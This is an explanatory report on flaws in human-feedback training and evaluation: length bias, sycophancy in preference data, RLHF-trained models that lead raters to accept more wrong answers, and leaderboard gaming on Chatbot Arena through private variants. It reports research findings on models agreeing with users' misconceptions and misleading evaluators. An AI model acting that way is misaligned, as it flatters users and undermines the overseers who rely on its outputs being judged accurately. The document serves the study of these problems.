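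They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the supervised one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models simulating people, and they may also favor long answers. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer, so training on length must have improved something besides length.

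The best fix depended on the data. Balancing the Stack Exchange comparisons by length produced shorter answers, which the simulated judges preferred to ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same fix left a reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. Slingshot AI still had problems with length in its chatbot Ash in 2026.

### Agreeable answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these differences. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured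 truthful answers.

The researchers then wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions, such as false beliefs about nutrition. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so part of this result may come from the model giving fuller answers higher scores. When the correction did explain the mistake, it usually scored higher than the answer that agreed with the user, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

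Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They weren't allowed to look anything up. They didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, so they could be persuaded by the agreeable answer but not flattered by it. That answer was unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts.

Later work has narrowed the claim that human preferences teach sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's comparisons and two other datasets, including Chatbot Arena, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper cites two other 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found slightly more sycophancy in preferred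 answers across four datasets, and the other found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships.

Sycophancy has persisted. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites 2025 studies in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, or supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it along with preference data.

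### More raters

Adding raters reduces random error because their mistakes partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. Suppose five people judge each wrong answer independently, every wrong answer is equally convincing, and the majority decides. With Wen and colleagues' figures for the task-specific reading reward, the chance that the panel accepts a wrong answer is as follows.

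| Raters | Before training (each accepts 41.0%) | After training (each accepts 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 65% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 25 | 18% | 94% |

A larger panel catches more wrong answers before training but accepts more of them afterwards, because the typical rater is then more likely to be wrong than right. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the change would be smaller, but a majority vote would still favour whatever most people believe about each answer.

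Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem. In this example, two raters give the same verdict on a wrong answer 52% of the time before training and 55% afterwards, so agreement rises even though their judgement gets worse. Clinicians who agree about ChatGPT's answers could likewise all be overlooking the same danger.

### Specialist raters, more time and better tools

Specialists help if they know something that other raters don't. Hosking and colleagues checked authoritative answers themselves and found about eleven times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did, but they may have done so because they took more care rather than because they knew more. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task had relevant training but still accepted almost half of the wrong programs. The study didn't compare them with more experienced programmers.

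The time limit almost certainly affected the results of the reading task. Raters had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The dataset's correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers can evidently do the task.

But better judgements help training only if the reward model is given the information they are based on. The task-specific reward model learned from the judgements of people with unlimited time, yet after training with it, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points, about the same as the 23.5 points with the general reward. The task-specific reward model wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't learn what those people had checked.

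Access to tools doesn't guarantee that raters use them well. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them per pair of answers, which gave them a reason to hurry. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study ran tests, but the wrong programs often passed them. A tool that suggested unusual inputs would probably have helped them more than extra time to test simple ones.

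Raters can sometimes wait to judge advice until they see how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) trained models on judgements made with simulated hindsight and tested them with 200 people in online-marketplace scenarios. Satisfaction with a model trained on immediate judgements fell sharply once people learned the outcome. The model trained with hindsight scored slightly lower for immediate satisfaction, but it scored higher after the outcome and served users' actual interests better. Waiting for the outcome suits shopping better than medicine or career advice, where the outcome may take years to become clear or never do so.

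### Separate questions and written critiques

In two studies, raters missed many errors even though they were asked about correctness separately from style, which should in theory stop a pleasant tone from hiding an error. Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether the answer was correct, and Hosking and colleagues had a separate question for factual errors.

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters' judgment on one question affects their judgment on others. When the researchers showed an answer beside the wrong prompt, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, even though the form asked whether the claims were true regardless of the prompt. Raters who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that depended more on those errors. A developer can therefore use separate questions to direct raters' attention, but raters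 still need a way to find out whether a claim is true.

A model-written critique could help raters by pointing to the line of code or the sentence in the passage that contradicts the answer, but it could also persuade them to reject a correct answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested most such aids without subtle, misleading errors, and cited a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

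A developer could test critiques by having raters judge both right and wrong answers and giving critiques to only half the raters. With about 170 wrong answers per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 65% to 50% in the share raters accept. The developer would also have to count the right answers that raters rejected, because critiques that called every answer wrong would appear to work well if the test included only wrong answers.

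### Automatic checks

A program's full set of tests is a much better reward than two easy tests. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with true correctness as the reward, checking programs against all their tests and reading answers against the known answers. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before. On programs, raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

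Human approval, however, rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, the reward depended on the answer chosen, not on the argument for it, so the arguments were often unconvincing and raters chose "unsure". A developer who compared the models by approval alone might have kept the ones that were better at misleading people. For tasks with a reliable check, it makes sense to use the check to determine correctness and have people judge clarity separately.

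Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they adapted had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but on their trained model it did little better than guessing. Success on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find faults that arise in ordinary training.

When answers to everyday requests can't be checked automatically, a developer can measure how easily they mislead raters. Each batch could include questions with known answers, along with wrong answers from the current model. OpenAI's test questions for its summarisation raters in 2019 used only the original model's output. If raters accepted 41% of 200 wrong answers in one round and 55% of 200 in the next, the 95% interval for the increase would be roughly 4 to 24 points. The developer could then spot the problem before using those judgements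 to train the next reward model.

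## Chatbot Arena as a development target

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous models. Its users' comparisons trained one of Wen and colleagues' reward models. Their votes also produce a widely cited ranking of chat models, and developers quote their scores when they release a model. Some developers also use the site before release to choose between candidates, and receive users' conversations to help improve their models. When developers use the same evaluation to develop a model and to report its quality, a high score may mean that the model is better, but it may also mean that the developer fitted the model to Arena's users, or tested many candidates and chose one that scored well by chance.

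### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the usual loss for reward models. On the scale familiar from chess, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

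P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should beat it 64% of the time. The ratings are fitted to all the votes together, so two models can be ranked without being compared directly. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, X is about 141 points above Z and should beat it 69% of the time. This inference assumes that the votes for both pairs came from similar prompts and similar people.

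### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted the model's value for money by citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as Chatbot Arena was called by then. That experimental version was different from the one people could download.

The site's operators responded within days, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and promised to rank the downloadable version. They wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by AI News, that the model was a "chat optimized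 version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025), answers in the published battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

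Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, so the announcement was not false, but it used the score to promote a model that had not received it. The votes may have been sincere. Without knowing what Meta changed between the versions, however, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap in scores came from presentation and how much from better answers.

### What style control corrects

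The operators already had a partial remedy for voters' taste for long answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the rating formula:

log-odds that the left answer wins = β(left) − β(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. A single fit to the votes estimates every β and γ. The first version covered answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a z of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33.

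In a hypothetical example, one model's answers are twice as long as another's and win 58% of the time, which gives it a lead of 56 rating points. If the length coefficient γ, estimated from all the site's votes, is 0.8, length accounts for 46 of those points, leaving a lead of 10.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

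Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate, and the formula may count some of the effect of accuracy as an effect of length. The formula also corrects only for listed features, so a developer can still gain points from a confident tone or from agreeing with the user, as long as these don't show up as length, formatting, emojis or sentiment.

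### Private variants and shared data

About three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Chatbot Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. They examined about two million battles and 243 models. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

A team can estimate which companies are testing which models by asking anonymous models to identify themselves and tracking their labels. By Singh and colleagues' count, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before Llama 4, and Google had 10. A company could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the score of the one it chose to release.

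To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different labels. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Chance alone would produce a gap of about that size. They also submitted two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is roughly 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

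Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. A company that served its model through its own interface saw every prompt sent to it, while others could request only a fifth of the data involving their models.

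To test whether such data helps, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures of equal size. GPT-4o compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
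| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena. This is weak evidence, because fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to teach a model more facts for a multiple-choice exam. Human comparisons on everyday requests from another source would have been a better test. The experiment does show that Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on Arena prompts, at least when GPT-4o judges them.

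### The operators' reply

The operators welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed several claims in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Open models receive little of the data | Open models have 40.9% of it, once open-weight models such as Llama are counted |
| Private testing can raise a score by 100 points | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes |
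| Identical models get different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap |
| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any provider may submit variants if there is capacity, and Cohere had tested nine |
| The testing policy is undisclosed | It has been public since March 2024 |
| Arena data can raise performance by 112% | The test used a fixed set of prompts and a model as judge, not the Arena's voters |

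Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Singh and colleagues' revised text gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, and the total of 38.6% is close to the operators' figure. Both sides also accept that the identical models' scores differed by chance. The operators take this as evidence that the ratings work as intended, but a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from such chance differences.

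The sides still disagree about access. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew about the option. Because the policy was published, the strongest form of the charge that private testing was "undisclosed" is hard to defend, though companies in close contact with the operators may still have been the main ones to use it. Nobody has shown how much the large companies trained on the data they received.

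### How much luck adds to the best of 27

The size of the selection effect can be calculated. Suppose that a developer's variants are all equally good and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error. The expected excess of the highest rating over the truth is

excess = standard error × c(n)

where c(n) is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. For 27 variants c is 2.0, so with a standard error of 10 points the best one will look about 20 points better than it is. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 52.9% of comparisons, enough to pass several rivals on a crowded leaderboard.

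The standard error of a model's Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, assuming well-measured opponents of similar strength and ignoring ties. A standard error of 10 points requires about 1,200 votes, and 5 points requires about 4,800.

| Variants tested | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 4,800 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
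| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

If 50 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes, the best would score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes were ties. The operators' estimate of 11 points is therefore reasonable for such variants. Singh and colleagues' simulations imply a much wider spread in scores between variants. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which would require standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. These two standard deviations can't describe the same set of variants, and neither comes from the scores of real private models.

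Real variants differ in quality too, so choosing the highest-scoring one also tends to find a better model. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and measurement error has the same standard deviation, the best-scoring of 27 variants will appear about 28 points above average but will really be about 14 points above it. Testing therefore helps developers find good models, as the operators argue, but also inflates the published score, as Singh and colleagues argue.

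New votes correct the inflated half. If the site pools 1,200 old votes with 2,000 new ones, a 20-point excess falls to 7.5 points. Dropping the old votes removes the whole excess. But new votes from the same public won't remove an advantage gained by fitting a model to that public's preferences, because the new voters share them.

### The rules in 2026

The site, now called Arena, has tightened its rules since the dispute. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 it began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model receives enough new votes. The operators had first proposed the label only for models from companies that tested more than 10 in parallel, and would have removed it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies however many models a company tests, but doesn't specify how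 many votes are enough.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, restricts listings to models that the public can use. A company that makes a model available early on the site and wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. This would have ruled out the Llama 4 arrangement. The April version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a provider choose a system prompt for its public model, but the October version does not mention this.

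Once Arena starts testing a public model, the provider can't stop the test or withhold the score. But companies may still test several variants of an unreleased model, see the results privately and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares conversation data to help them improve. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena did neither, though it now keeps a public list of retired models, which they had also recommended.

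In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. A developer could tune a model against these rankings far faster than against live votes, but would run the same risk of overoptimisation as in OpenAI's summarisation experiments.

### Two ways to reuse a test

Statisticians studied this problem before chat models existed. In a machine learning competition, entrants submit programs, and the organiser scores them on a held-out set of examples with known labels. Each score reveals a little about the set, so an entrant who submits often enough can use the scores to fit the set without seeing it.

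*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposed a procedure called Thresholdout. It takes the same measurement on the training data, which the analyst may examine freely, and on the held-out data. If the two results are close, Thresholdout returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst can't work backwards from the exact point where the answers change.

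Suppose the threshold is about 3 percentage points. If a model scores 80% on the training data and 79% on the held-out data, the analyst receives a score of 80%. If another model scores 86% and 78%, the analyst might receive 78.4%, which shows that the model has overfitted. Each such correction uses up part of a fixed budget because it reveals something about the held-out data. A careful analyst can therefore check many models against the same held-out data, but one who keeps overfitting can check fewer.

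*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for leaderboards. The organiser stores the best score so far and releases a new one only if a submission beats it by a set margin, rounding the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again. For example, if the published best on Arena were 1300 and the margin were 25 points, private scores of 1308, 1296 and 1331 would be reported as 1300, 1300 and 1325. An entrant can't climb by collecting many small, lucky gains because it never learns which submissions had them.

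The Ladder can achieve its guarantee because it has to be accurate only about the best submission so far. Earlier results had shown that giving accurate answers about every submission was infeasible in a very similar setting. Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle competition.

Requiring a variant to beat the current model by a margin can also reject real improvements. In the example of 27 variants, if all of them equal a well-measured current model and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the chance that at least one beats it by more than 25 points is about 15%. But a variant that really is 20 points better would pass that 25-point margin only 31% of the time. Collecting more votes reduces both kinds of error.

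Entrants with several accounts weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples the Ladder needs to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Twenty-seven private variants, each with its own score, resemble 27 accounts, so the organiser would need about 27 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

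### When the prompts and the judges change

These guarantees assume that the held-out examples come from one fixed source and that the entrant sees only the scores. A competition can also use stored labels to grade any new program immediately, whereas human evaluation needs people to judge each new model's answers. Arena's steady supply of new votes is an advantage because developers can't memorise votes that nobody has cast yet. But Arena gives developers conversations as well as scores, and neither procedure accounts for this.

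Some prompts also repeat from month to month. Of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues received, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Over longer periods the mix changes a good deal, and the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix shifted changed the final ranking, because the retired model's results no longer reflected what voters were asking. A Ladder that compares this month's score with a record from last year has the same weakness.

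Arena's voters also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% across all the votes. It rose in each of fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes that named a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

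The rise persisted when the researchers accounted for prompt difficulty, language and content. It also appeared within individual voters over time, at 1.90 points a month, although the researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which fits with expectations rising generally as better models appeared.

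Developers can therefore reuse comparisons more safely than judgments of whether an answer is acceptable. A reward model trained on "both are bad" labels from several years would learn a mixture of standards. Chen and colleagues corrected most of the drift by estimating each month's change from votes on other unchanged models, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Any developer that keeps an old model available can do something similar by including it in every evaluation.

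### Keeping the final test apart

The developer with 27 variants can use Arena votes to choose one and still report an honest result. After choosing, it stops changing that version, collects prompts it hasn't used before, and has people compare the version with the current model once. About 2,400 votes that name a winner would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point lead. The developer then publishes the result of this comparison instead of the score it used to choose the version, and releases the version it tested.

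OpenAI tested InstructGPT partly with labellers who had produced none of its training data. A developer using Chatbot Arena as a target should also draw the new raters from a different audience, such as customers or specialists. If the chosen variant gains 40 points among Arena voters but only 5 among the hospital administrators who will use it for paperwork, the developer has learned little from the Arena rating about its value in hospitals. The administrators' judgments may have other faults, but the model hasn't been trained to please them.

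A third evaluation should stay out of development. A team that doesn't train models could hold the prompts, include an unchanged reference model each time, and tell the developers only whether a candidate has passed by a set margin. Repeated attempts would still reveal something about the test, so the team should limit and record them. When a candidate fails, its developers should often read the bad answers, which may contain the next useful finding. Once they have, the team needs new prompts before it tests the repaired model.
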